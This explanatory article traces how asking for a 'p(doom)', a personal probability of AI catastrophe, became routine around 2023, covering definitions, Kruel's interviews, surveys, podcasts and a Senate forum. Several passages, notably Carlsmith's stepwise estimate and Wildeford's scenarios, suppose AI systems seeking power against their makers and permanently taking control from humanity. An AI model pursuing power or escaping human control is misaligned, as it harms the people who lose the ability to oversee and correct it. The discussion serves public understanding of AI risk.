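# "What Is Your P(doom)?": How Asking for a Personal Probability of AI Catastrophe Became Routine in 2023

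## What does the question "what is your p(doom)?" ask for?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI's long-term risks by asking every guest for their p(doom), according to people in the room cited in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). The answers varied widely, some guests declined to give one, and Schumer kept his own figure private.

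The question became common in the AI industry during 2023, as journalists, podcast hosts and people who worked in technology asked one another for a number, often without saying what it should measure. Anyone who answers has to decide which outcome the number refers to, then estimate the probability of something that has never happened.

### A percentage for an event that can happen only once

Most of the percentages people meet in daily life come from counting. If 3 in every 1,000 houses in a town burn in a given year, an insurer can put the risk of fire at 0.3%, and that figure doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. This is the frequency interpretation of probability, and it fails when there is nothing to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* calls this "the problem of the single case". A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of either 0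 or 1, even if the coin is fair, and nobody can rerun a presidential election to see how often each candidate wins. The same problem applies to AI catastrophe, because there are no earlier civilisations in which to count how often it happened.

The alternative is to treat a probability as a measure of belief, as the mathematician Augustus De Morgan did in 1847. A subjective probability measures how strongly a particular person expects something, so each person with a view on AI catastrophe can have a different probability for it.

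Philosophers have long used betting to define a person's probability for an event. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The person's probability is the price at which they would be equally content to buy or sell the ticket, so a price of 10 pence means 10%. This method is hard to apply to the end of the world, because the winner would probably be unable to spend the money. At the time of the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain made such a bet, with a payout of a million pounds if he was right. The usual solution is to drop the wager and ask only what price the person considers fair. "My p(doom) is 10%" then means that 10 pence would be a fair price for the £1 ticket if somebody could settle the bet and the winnings still had value.

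Logic puts some limits on these prices. Someone who gave doom a 10% chance and no doom only 80% would have to accept 10 pence and 80 pence as fair prices for the two tickets. A stranger could then buy both from them for 90 pence and collect £1 whatever happened. To rule out such a sure loss, people must choose numbers that obey the ordinary rules of probability. On the most permissive view, the only other requirement is that they revise those numbers in the standard way when new evidence arrives. One person can therefore say 1% and another 90% without either making a mistake in logic.

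We can check a weather forecaster by taking all the days when the forecaster gave a 10% chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about one in ten of them. We can't check a p(doom) this way, because there is only one outcome, and in the worst case nobody would survive to check it. A listener mainly learns about the speaker's state of mind from a p(doom), so it matters a great deal whether the speaker had that state of mind before being asked.

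On the betting account, a person may not have had a p(doom). Some people would refuse to name a fair price, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry warns that coercing them into a bet may not reveal their genuine opinion. Others have a range of prices. Someone who would pay up to 5 pence for the ticket but would not sell it for less than 30 has no single price, and "about 10%" would describe that belief poorly. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Outsiders tend to interpret the same 10% as they would the failure rate of an aircraft.

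### What the question leaves open

Axios explained Schumer's question as asking for the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "being disastrous for humanity". AGI is, roughly, AI that matches humans in every area. To answer carefully, a guest would have had to decide which outcomes count as disastrous, by what date, whether to assume that somebody builds AGI, whether to allow for human efforts to prevent the disaster, and whether to report a private judgement or one that gives weight to other people's. Even two options for each of these five choices would produce 32 different questions.

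**Outcomes.** In the narrowest sense, "doom" means that everyone dies. Many people use it for any existential catastrophe, which also includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world run by AI systems in which people can never regain control. The *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, uses an even broader definition, which can include social collapse after a large cyberattack.

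The answer can vary widely depending on which outcome counts as doom. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), gave several probabilities in 2023, including a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI and a 46% chance that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. Both figures appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

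The gap is wider for the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who once divided the rest of the century into scenarios with a probability for each. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table of published figures, includes the breakdown. Wildeford gave 13% to a rogue AI taking lasting control, 7% to a catastrophe through the abuse of animals or digital minds, 4% to a group of people seizing the world with AI's help, 1% to extinction by a rogue AI, and 0.2% to a human takeover that ends in extinction. These add up to 25.2%, including 1.2% for extinction. Wildeford could therefore have truthfully answered "25%" or "1%", depending on whether "doom" meant all of these outcomes or only extinction.

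A commenter on Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, gave a hypothetical example of how different definitions of doom can cause misunderstanding. Alice and Bob both think that AI will very probably take control away from humanity without killing everyone. Alice counts that as doom and says 90%. Bob counts only extinction and says 5%, adding that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks humanity will probably stay in control, but Bob thinks a loss of control is 95% likely and is willing to accept that to build AI.

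People answering the question may have different periods in mind. King lists "within 5-10 years" and "within 80-200 years" among its meanings, and notes that the podcast host Lex Fridman apparently means any point in the indefinite future. Someone who thinks the risk is a steady 1% a year should answer about 10% for the next decade and about 63% for the next century. (The chance of surviving the century is 0.99^100, or about 37%.) Real estimates can therefore look similar while covering different periods. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, said in 2026 that the odds of extinction within a decade were over 10%. The philosopher Toby Ord also gave 10%, in 2020, but for an existential catastrophe at any time up to 2120.

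**Whether AGI arrives.** Ord gave his 10% figure without assuming that anyone would build a machine more intelligent than humans. Assuming that someone does so this century, he put the conditional probability at 20%. The two figures are consistent if Ord thought such a machine about as likely as not, because half of 20% is 10%.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built a whole estimate out of conditional steps in 2021, each one assuming those before it:

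- By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically at an advanced level: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
- Building systems that do not seek power against their makers' wishes proves much harder than building attractive ones that do: 40%.
- Some systems in use do seek power, with very large damage: 65%.
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
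- That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplying all six probabilities gives about 5%. Someone who assumes such systems are coming would leave out the first probability, 65%, and get about 8%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

A person's p(doom) depends on whether it allows for efforts to prevent the catastrophe. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave estimated the chance that AI causes significant harm at 60 to 70% if nobody does any safety work, 30 to 40% with a middling effort and 10 to 20% with the best effort one could hope for. AI Impacts treats the middle estimate as his actual forecast. An estimate that leaves out these efforts is closer to a warning than a forecast. An estimate that includes them can still be ambiguous. According to a footnote on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one person may give a high number because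 they think the world mostly cannot prevent the catastrophe, and another because they think the world could prevent it but won't. Two people who both say 80% for these different reasons would disagree about whether there is any point in campaigning.

An independent impression is what a person would estimate from their own reasoning alone. An all-things-considered view is their estimate after giving weight to what others believe. *Independent impression*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, traces the idea to the blog Overcoming Bias, where a commenter named Rolf Nelson complained that there was no accepted term for people's opinions before they took in everyone else's.

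It is often sensible to adjust a probability to take account of other people's opinions. Most people who hear a good forecaster give a 10% chance of rain simply adopt 10%. On a question where nobody has a track record, people more often defer only partly. Someone who reasons alone to 40%, then gives equal weight to a respected colleague's 10%, ends up at 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, has given estimates both with and without this kind of adjustment. He said in 2024 that he personally thought the risk was more than 50%, but his better-known figure of 10 to 20% takes into account the opinions of people he knows. An interviewer who asks only for "your p(doom)" could get either kind of estimate.

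### One person, four answers

An invented example shows how much these choices can change a person's answer even when her beliefs stay the same. Ruth thinks there is a 60% chance that human-level AI will exist by 2100. If it does, she sees a 10% chance that everyone dies and a separate 20% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Both figures cover the period up to 2100 and account for whatever humanity does to protect itself. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes she also thinks that AI below human level could cause neither outcome.

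| What Ruth counts as doom | Assuming human-level AI by 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 10% | 60% × 10% = 6% |
| Extinction or permanent loss of control | 10% + 20% = 30% | 60% × 30% = 18% |

She can add the 10% and the 20% because extinction and survival without control cannot both happen. The multiplication is easier to see with a hundred imaginary centuries. Human-level AI arrives in 60 of them. Six of those 60 (10%) end in extinction, and another 12 (20%) end in permanent loss of control. In the other 40, the AI never arrives and neither disaster happens. The probability of extinction is therefore 6% across all hundred centuries and 10% across the 60 with human-level AI, while the probability of either disaster is 18% across all hundred and 30% across the 60.

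So Ruth can truthfully answer 6%, 10%, 18% or 30%, and the largest is five times the smallest. An interviewer who heard "6%" from her in March and "30%" in June might well report that she had become much more worried.

The reverse also happens. Suppose Martin thinks human-level AI is only 20% likely by 2100, but is 90% sure that it would end in extinction or permanent loss of control if it came. His overall figure is 20% × 90%, or 18%, the same as Ruth's. But if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, her figure would rise to 30% and his to 90%.

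### Why people compared the numbers anyway

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists published answers ranging from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Grey and Segerie warn that the estimates are hard to compare because many experts give no time frame, they define doom differently, and their figures depend heavily on assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond. There is also no standard method for calculating a p(doom).

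Better definitions would deal with much of that, but they would do less about two other suspicions over where the numbers given in 2023 came from. One is that people pressed for a p(doom) made up an estimate on the spot, which then sounded like a settled belief. The other is that people picked up figures from one another's answers, so that ten people saying "about 10%" might reflect the thinking of only two or three. The two problems could easily reinforce each other, since people with no number of their own have the most reason to borrow one.

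## Who asked for such numbers before 2023?

The abbreviation "p(doom)" probably comes from the programmer Tim Tyler, who wondered in a LessWrong comment on 25 May 2009 why p(doom) had "apparently been so consistently overestimated". Tyler meant the end of the world from any cause, not AI in particular. People had predicted it for thousands of years, and by Tyler's account the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic clock on which midnight stands for global catastrophe, had stood at about five minutes to midnight for over 50 years. Tyler suspected that some forecasters wanted to play the hero, and that others had noticed that predictions of doom sell well. Tyler remarked that the astronomer Martin Rees had mentioned a probability of 0.5 early in the book *Our Final Century* and that people paid attention. Another reader replied that there were now plausible ways for the world to end, unlike in the time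 of earlier prophets.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, started LessWrong in 2009 as a forum about how to reason well. Its regulars and the readers of a few related blogs call themselves rationalists. They try to hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. The term "p(doom)" follows the mathematical notation P(A) for the probability of A.

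They use numbers mainly because they can update a number when they learn something new. Someone might give catastrophe a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then learn something that is twice as likely to be true in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Their odds double to 2 to 9, and the probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%. Someone who had only said "unlikely" could not do this calculation. A LessWrong commenter added that when the possible loss is enormous, the difference between two very small probabilities can matter a great deal, so "practically zero" is too vague an answer.

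### Alexander Kruel's emails

In 2011 a LessWrong user named Alexander Kruel began emailing researchers to ask for their probabilities of AI catastrophe. He wrote first to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who never replied. Kruel told the researchers that he was not a journalist, had no academic post and was interviewing them informally for a community blog. He published the replies on LessWrong, where *Interview series on risks from AI* lists the participants. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, there were 37, and most seemed to find human extinction from human-level AI implausible. Most worked on AI or in computer science, but Kruel also questioned the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman. The interviews ran until 2013, according to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020).

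Kruel kept changing his question about extinction. In June 2011 he asked Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, for the probability "of us being wiped out by badly done AI". Schmidhuber answered, "Low for the next few months" (*Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*). The final version asked how likely it was that a self-modifying AI that nobody could prove safe would wipe out humanity within a century. Kruel also wrote it as a conditional probability, P(human extinction by AI | such an AI is created), where the vertical bar means "given that". He thus specified the outcome, the period and whether to assume that the AI is created, all of which most interviewers in 2023 left open.

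The answers below come from his early rounds, including *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* and *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, and from *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*. The wording of the questions varied a little between them.

| Whom Kruel asked | Answer on human extinction |
|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | Zero |
| Nils Nilsson | 0.01% this century |
| Tim Finin | 0.1% |
| Brandon Rohrer | Under 1% |
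| Michael Littman | "Epsilon", a mathematician's term for a tiny quantity |
| Paul Cohen | Near zero |
| Hector Levesque | Low |
| J. Storrs Hall | Unlikely but not inconceivable |
| Peter Bentley | No figure; a pot plant is likelier to take over the world |
| David Plaisted | No figure; people will take safeguards |
| Pei Wang | No figure; "probability" makes little sense here |
| William Uther | No figure; the question is not well specified |

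Some of the people who gave numbers made it fairly clear that they had not had them in mind before they were asked. Rohrer, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, called his answers "wild-ass guesses". Nilsson, who helped found AI as a discipline, said his might be hasty and thanked Kruel for the chance to think about the questions. Plaisted had wondered about such things for a long time but offered no probability.

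Nilsson's figures also puzzled readers who compared them. He gave a 90% chance that a human-level AI would improve itself to superhuman ability within five years, but only a 0.01% chance of extinction this century. One reader defended him on the grounds that Nilsson measured intelligence by the share of human jobs a machine could do, and a machine that can do most jobs need not want to take over. Cohen seems to have ignored the condition in the question. He thought that general reasoning was still well beyond anyone's grasp and that humanity would probably wreck its own research base first. These are reasons to doubt that the AI will be built, but they have little bearing on what would follow if it were.

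The historian Richard Carrier gave very different probabilities for two ways AI could end *Homo sapiens*. Assuming that anyone builds human-level AI, he put the chance that humans will eventually choose to replace themselves with machine successors at over 90%. His figures imply a chance of around one in a hundred billion billion, or less, that AI will wipe people out against their will. His answer to a question about "extinction" could therefore be "almost certainly" or "practically never", depending on which outcome the word meant.

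With his first round, Kruel published eleven anonymous replies from people who had declined to answer or did not want their answers made public. One was a roboticist who avoided speculation, and another thought forecasting AI was best left to science fiction writers. A third supported asking for probabilities, but only from experts who knew the subject, and added that "in private in a bar I may be more forthcoming". Others mentioned company policy or discomfort with a public audience. Several said more or less that they had no opinion, but not everyone who refused lacked one.

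The interviews were not independent of one another. Kruel's email named the people he had already interviewed, whose answers were online. Rohrer had enjoyed reading the earlier responses, and Bentley wrote that he agreed with Pat Hayes. Kruel also wanted to raise awareness, telling LessWrong readers that if he wrote to everyone, they would at least have heard of the risks and might think twice when they noticed something dramatic.

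Several people objected to the questions. Littman, who builds robots that learn, compared the constant questions about Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, to "have you stopped beating your wife". A LessWrong commenter warned that loaded wording might make researchers less receptive to serious arguments about AI risk. Another, Steve Rayhawk, worried that just receiving the questions and thinking about how to answer could harden a researcher's opinion. He had suggested an extra question about theories of ideal AI, partly to slow down unthinking dismissals. He noted that a scientific survey would have to ask it of only some respondents to measure its effect, but Kruel added it without running that experiment.

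### Shane Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%"

Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind the year before, answered Kruel in 2011. Legg's version of the question was about "negative" consequences of badly done AI, which Kruel defined as human extinction. Legg replied that this depended a lot on definitions. He thought that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would probably play a part, but that extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. For the one-year version he wrote, "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

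Legg's reply shows that he took the danger seriously, and he also ranked AI as the number one risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. But his answer could mean anything from 5% to 50%, which is an odd thing to call a probability. Later lists of p(doom) values include it anyway.

In the same email, Legg gave a more considered answer about when human-level AI would arrive than about whether it would kill everyone. He put the chance of its arrival at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He already held this view. At the end of 2011 he wrote that he was once again leaving his forecast unchanged, and he has since told TIME that the 2028 date is more than two decades old.

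### Asking the people who worked on the risk

Almost none of Kruel's respondents worked on preventing an AI catastrophe. For several years after his interviews, it was surprisingly hard to find out what the people who did that work believed. In the comments on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, a post about a safety researcher's views, one reader said they knew of few safety researchers who had publicly said how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Another reader had just started collecting such estimates.

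Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to fill this gap with a survey in May 2021. Yudkowsky had co-founded MIRI, and its staff tended to be the most pessimistic in the field. Bensinger sent the survey to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also passed it to OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centres (the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley) and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the work on AI risk. It reached about 117 people, and 44 replied.

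He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity did not do enough technical research on AI safety. He also asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The mean answer to the first question was about 30% and the median was 20%. For the second, the mean was about 40% and the median was 30%.

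The answers behind these averages varied widely. One person answered the two questions with 1.9% and 2%, another with 98% and 96%. A third person gave 20% to the question about research and 90% to the one about AI systems, because they thought research was necessary but far from sufficient. Someone who gave 50% to the question about AI systems added that the answer was more like 15% on the question's most plausible narrow reading. Although the respondents' job was to think about the risk, many said that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable, or that they might have given different ones after more thought.

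Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to roughly the outcome in his question about research. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did so. That share was lower than he had predicted, but the overall results were higher than most earlier estimates, and a reader who kept a database of such estimates couldn't work out why.

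Bensinger himself said he might have influenced the answers. Respondents might have known that he gave a high probability or that he worked at MIRI, and some might have been following the forum discussion that prompted the survey. A researcher who had helped run another survey of the field thought this was probably part of the reason the answers to Bensinger's survey were higher. The other survey's 75 respondents gave a mean of 23% and a median of only 10%, although it asked about any existential catastrophe due to AI, a broader category that should have drawn higher answers.

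MIRI's staff account for some of the gap. They made up 5 of the 27 people in Bensinger's survey who named an employer, against 1 of 43 in the other survey, and their mean answer to the question about AI systems was 80%. But the median among staff of the other organisations was still 26%. Bensinger pointed to the answer format as another cause. He had asked for a number, while the other survey offered a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%, which might have led people to think a low answer was normal. Nobody sent out the same questions under a different name, so the effect of Bensinger's reputation can't be separated from the other differences between the surveys.

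Pressure could also lower people's answers. In an earlier survey, one commenter had felt a little uneasy about giving 65% to things they expected many reputable colleagues to put at 10%, but did so anyway. The same person had noticed that their estimates of how soon powerful AI would arrive were oddly low when they talked to people whom a high number might put off.

### Numbers with an argument attached

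Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% dates from the same spring as Bensinger's survey. Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, multiplied the probabilities of six conditional steps and justified each one in a long report, so readers can disagree with a particular step. A reader who accepts his other numbers but changes the one for the difficulty of building systems that do not seek power from 40% to 80% gets about 10%. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to above 10% in May 2022.

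In August 2022, Holden Karnofsky, one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, published what later became known as his "10–90%". He was writing about a "nearcast", a forecast that assumes powerful AI arrives soon, in a world much like the present one. Even with that assumption, he found the question far from easy. His main point was that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. He was setting limits on what he considered a reasonable opinion rather than stating his own probability, and he gave no reason to read his view as 50%.

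### Who had a number by the end of 2022?

The people who worked on long-term AI risk, and the rationalists and effective altruists who read them, mostly had numbers before any journalist asked. They had published them, argued over the definitions and in some cases revised them. An interviewer in 2023 is therefore unlikely to have made them invent an opinion on the spot, although the interviewer may well have got a tidier figure than they believed in. It is much more plausible that they had influenced each other, because they had been reading one another's estimates for years.

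The case is weaker for AI researchers outside that circle. Many had answered a survey question about extinction, mainly in the large surveys by AI Impacts, but that shows only that they could give a number when asked. The replies to Kruel suggest that in the early 2010s these researchers usually offered a word such as "low", a joke about pot plants or no opinion at all. Some may have worked out a probability over the next ten years, as AI improved, but the interviews don't show how many.

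For the politicians, executives and reporters who joined in during 2023, there is no comparable record. Neither Kruel nor Bensinger had asked them.

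## How did it become a standard question in 2023?

In the first half of 2023, people began arguing about AI catastrophe on podcasts rather than web forums, and hosts who had never worked on AI safety started asking their guests for the odds. ChatGPT had been out for a few months. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March, and a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI followed on 30 May.

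### Three interviews on a cryptocurrency podcast

On 20 February, the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, hosted by Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, released *We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). Adams said the episode would cover four questions: whether ChatGPT had begun a new era, what a superintelligence would look like, why it would almost certainly end humanity, and whether anyone could do anything about that. Yudkowsky could address all four without giving a percentage. When Adams asked how worried people should be about ChatGPT itself, Yudkowsky answered "Zero", because it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong, but he expected a later AI to kill everyone.

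The hosts were unprepared for this. Hoffman said they had dropped the rest of their plan because it seemed pointless. Adams admitted that he had sometimes asked several questions at once and that he didn't know enough to disagree fully with his guest.

The hosts then interviewed the economist Robin Hanson, who had been arguing with Yudkowsky about AI for more than a decade, and after him Paul Christiano, in *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), released on 24 April. In *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, Hoffman summarized for subscribers what all three guests had said. He wrote that Yudkowsky thought humanity was "almost certainly" too late to solve the problem, and that Hanson thought disaster was possible but not probable. The hosts had asked Christiano directly, "What are our chances of the AI alignment doom scenario playing out?"

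Christiano answered 10 to 20%, and Hoffman repeated that range three times in one short paragraph. Within about two months, the show's hosts had gone from asking how AI might kill everyone to asking how likely that was. They did not use the abbreviation "p(doom)" in the question Hoffman quoted, and they did not define the "doom scenario."

Another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, interviewed Yudkowsky for four hours that spring. Patel wrote in the episode description (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*) that he had spent the time trying to come up with reasons why AI might not kill everyone. He directed impatient listeners to a stretch of more than an hour about why he still thought doom was "unlikely". Lex Fridman, Logan Bartlett and the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours also published long interviews about AI risk in 2023.

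These interviews probably did more to make the subject familiar than to spread the question itself. A listener who has heard four hours of argument about whether AI will kill everyone needs little explanation to understand "what's your p(doom)?" Not every interview should be counted as an early use of the question, since a host can discuss the end of the world for hours without asking for a percentage.

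### From in-joke to interview question

By July, reporters had noticed the term. Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported that AI experts were asking one another for their p(doom), and said the question had started as "a dark in-joke". Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, told the ABC that his was about 20%.

By that summer, the term P(doom) had reached skeptics. A writer at the University of Massachusetts Boston's Applied Ethics Center, who thought fears of an AI apocalypse were an overblown distraction, used it in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The writer observed that executives and safety researchers had been offering P(doom) predictions "for the past few months".

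Both reports were about insiders. In November, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, the hosts of the New York Times' technology podcast *Hard Fork*, put the question to a public official. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, answered about 15%. The hosts remarked that they asked many of their guests the same thing, which is better evidence that the question had become routine than any single interview.

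### The Senate forum of 6 December

Schumer asked his question at the eighth of nine "AI Insight Forums", meetings where senators heard from invited experts. He organised them with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The morning session on 6 December covered long-term risks and doomsday scenarios, and the afternoon session covered national security.

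According to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*, the guests that morning included Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, and Robert Playter, the chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, also spoke to the paper about the discussion. Schumer was questioning people with very different jobs, some at companies trying to build the technology.

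The question does not appear in Schumer's prepared speech, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), so he must have added it on the day or asked it after the speech. He planned an hour on the risks and an hour on possible solutions, and said the aim was to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms" without causing panic. He listed possible topics, such as whether companies should publish their models for anyone to use and whether other countries would slow down if the United States did. He also asked everybody to find new comparisons for AI instead of the usual ones, such as fire, electricity, nuclear power and bioweapons.

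One anonymous participant told Axios that it was "kind of surreal" and that the answers varied widely or were withheld. Schumer confirmed that the topic had come up but would not give his own number. Axios did not report who said what, so it's impossible to tell whether the people who declined had no estimate or had one they didn't want to share with a senator. Kruel had received both kinds of refusal in 2011.

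Attendees told the Washington Examiner that some participants were convinced AGI threatened humanity's existence, while others doubted that anyone would build it in the near term. These views answer different questions, and a single probability would not show which one a guest had in mind. Schumer told reporters that some guests were less alarmed than he had expected.

Young told reporters that it would be easy to sort risks into "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level", but that there were "many gradations in between". He hoped for a vocabulary and a method for measuring them. He seems to have wanted a way to compare how severe risks are, but a p(doom) measures only how likely the worst case is. Someone who expected AI to cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and nothing worse, could truthfully answer 0%.

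After the forums Rounds said that the group was considering "five or six" bills, but he would not name them.

### The explanatory articles

On the day of the forum, the New York Times published Roose's column "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". Fast Company and Business Insider published explainers the next day. Fast Company's was *P(doom) is AI’s latest apocalypse metric. Here’s how to calculate your score* (2023). Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) described the term as "apparently sweeping the tech world".

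The Business Insider article quoted the Times column, so the three pieces were not independent reports of a trend, and at least some of that week's coverage was journalists reacting to other journalists.

Business Insider described p(doom) as a score out of 100 and said a high one "means you're a doomer". The writer's own was "very low — maybe 0.05", which is 1 in 2,000 on that scale but 1 in 20 if meant as a probability between 0 and 1. Readers had no way to tell which was meant. The answer was also partly a joke, since the writer's reasons for optimism included humanity's invention of an alcoholic drink and then of a version without the alcohol.

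These cases show that podcasters were asking for odds by April, that reporters knew the abbreviation by July and that a Senate leader was using it by December. They can't show how much more often people asked the question in December than in April. Articles that explain a term also tend to appear after it is already common among the people who use it, so the cluster of these articles in December probably marks when editors noticed the term.

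### The question after 2023

Silicon Valley slang often fades, but "p(doom)" was still in use in 2024, when the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its new record label p(doom) Records. By then there were also podcasts on which the question could become a regular feature.

Liron Shapira, who calls himself an AI doomer, hosts *Doom Debates*, a show in which he argues with guests about whether AI will destroy humanity. He has made the question a named segment. The contents list of *I Challenged DON’T LOOK UP’s Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*, his interview with the journalist David Sirota, includes "What's Your P(Doom)?" followed by a trademark sign. Shapira also asked the question in the montage of clips that opens the episode. In that clip, Sirota described his outlook instead of giving a probability. He said that his optimism was always wrestling with his pessimism,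 and ended, "I ultimately am not a doomer."

Destiny, a live streamer and political commentator, was the guest on a February 2026 episode. About three minutes in, Shapira announced "the biggest question of the show" and a jingle repeated the phrase. He said that a wild guess would do, even if it was off by a factor of ten, so an answer of 5% could mean anything from 0.5% to 50%. Destiny first asked whether "doom" meant AI destroying the entire planet, and Shapira replied, "Yeah, pretty much."

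Shapira titled the episode "Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End". He asks guests for their number early and then argues with them for an hour, so he can also use it to measure whether he has changed their minds.

Fridman put the question more gently to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, in June 2025. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* has a chapter called "P(doom)", which begins about 45 minutes in. Fridman introduced the question as "one more kitchen question", the sort of thing people chat about in an office kitchen, and called p(doom) a "ridiculous concept". He explained it as the probability that AGI, followed by a superintelligence, might destroy human civilisation. He gave his own figure, about 10%, before asking for Pichai's.

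Pichai didn't give one. He said it was "probably another micro kitchen conversation that pops up once in a while", which suggests that Google's staff were asking one another too. A few minutes earlier, when Fridman asked whether AGI might arrive by 2030, Pichai had guessed that it would come slightly later. Shane Legg had also been more definite about dates than about extinction in his reply to Kruel.

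Pichai thought the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but he was optimistic because everyone would have a motive to work together to reduce p(doom) if it became high. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the risk would be 40% if nobody reacted, and that the world's response would cut it by three quarters. Pichai could then have expressed the same view as either 40% or 10%, depending on whether he counted that response. Counting it makes the estimate harder, because how much people respond depends partly on how high they think the risk is.

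Fridman replied that people should also ask about the probability of doom without AI, since AI might save humanity from other threats. Suppose again that civilisation has a 15% chance of destroying itself without advanced AI, and that building AI reduces that chance to 3% but adds a separate 10% chance that AI destroys civilisation. If the two disasters can't both happen, the total risk with AI is 13%. On these invented figures, someone with a p(doom) of 10% who cares only about survival should want AI built. Neither man gave numbers for this comparison.

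The question became routine in 2023 mainly in the technology industry, among the reporters who cover it and, briefly, at the Senate forum. Most of the public still didn't know about it three years later. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X that accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, and Axios described an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of human extinction.

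### What makes it a ritual

Asking for a p(doom) became a ritual in the technology industry. People ask at recognisable moments, in nearly the same words each time, and partly because others expect it. Everybody knows what an answer should look like.

In *The doom scale*, Nicole Levin, an executive at an AI start-up, recalls a party at a San Francisco house shared by ten technology workers. Shortly after they started talking, a researcher named Kevin asked for her p(doom) as if he were asking about her weekend plans. In almost a year in the city, she had heard the question many times as a casual opening line. Her article has no date, but she puts OpenAI's value at more than $300 billion, which fits 2025.

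In his emails, Kruel took a sentence or more to ask about extinction because he was trying to say exactly what he meant. Later wordings are much shorter and omit most of the details.

| Who asked | Outcome | Period | What to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, final version of his email | AI wipes out humanity | A century | Someone builds a self-modifying AI that nobody can prove safe |
| Bankless, April 2023 | "The AI alignment doom scenario" | Not stated | Not stated |
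| Schumer, December 2023, as Axios explained it | AGI is disastrous for humanity | Not stated | Not stated |
| Fridman, June 2025 | AGI and then superintelligence destroy human civilisation | Not stated | Not stated |
| Shapira, February 2026 | General AI destroys the whole planet, "pretty much" | Not stated | Not stated |

The word "your" matters too, because "What's your p(doom)?" implies that the other person already has one, as asking for their shoe size would. Someone asked "How likely do you think it is that AI will kill everyone?" can more easily answer "I've never thought about it". The second request at Levin's party was even shorter: "What's your number?"

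People at parties use p(doom) as an opening line, and Schumer also asked about it at the start. Interviewers vary more in their timing. Shapira asked Destiny after three minutes and Sirota after nearly half an hour, while Fridman asked Pichai with well over half an hour left. Both hosts set the question apart from the rest of the conversation, Shapira with a jingle and Fridman with an apology for how silly it sounded. This lets guests know that they can answer without defending a whole theory.

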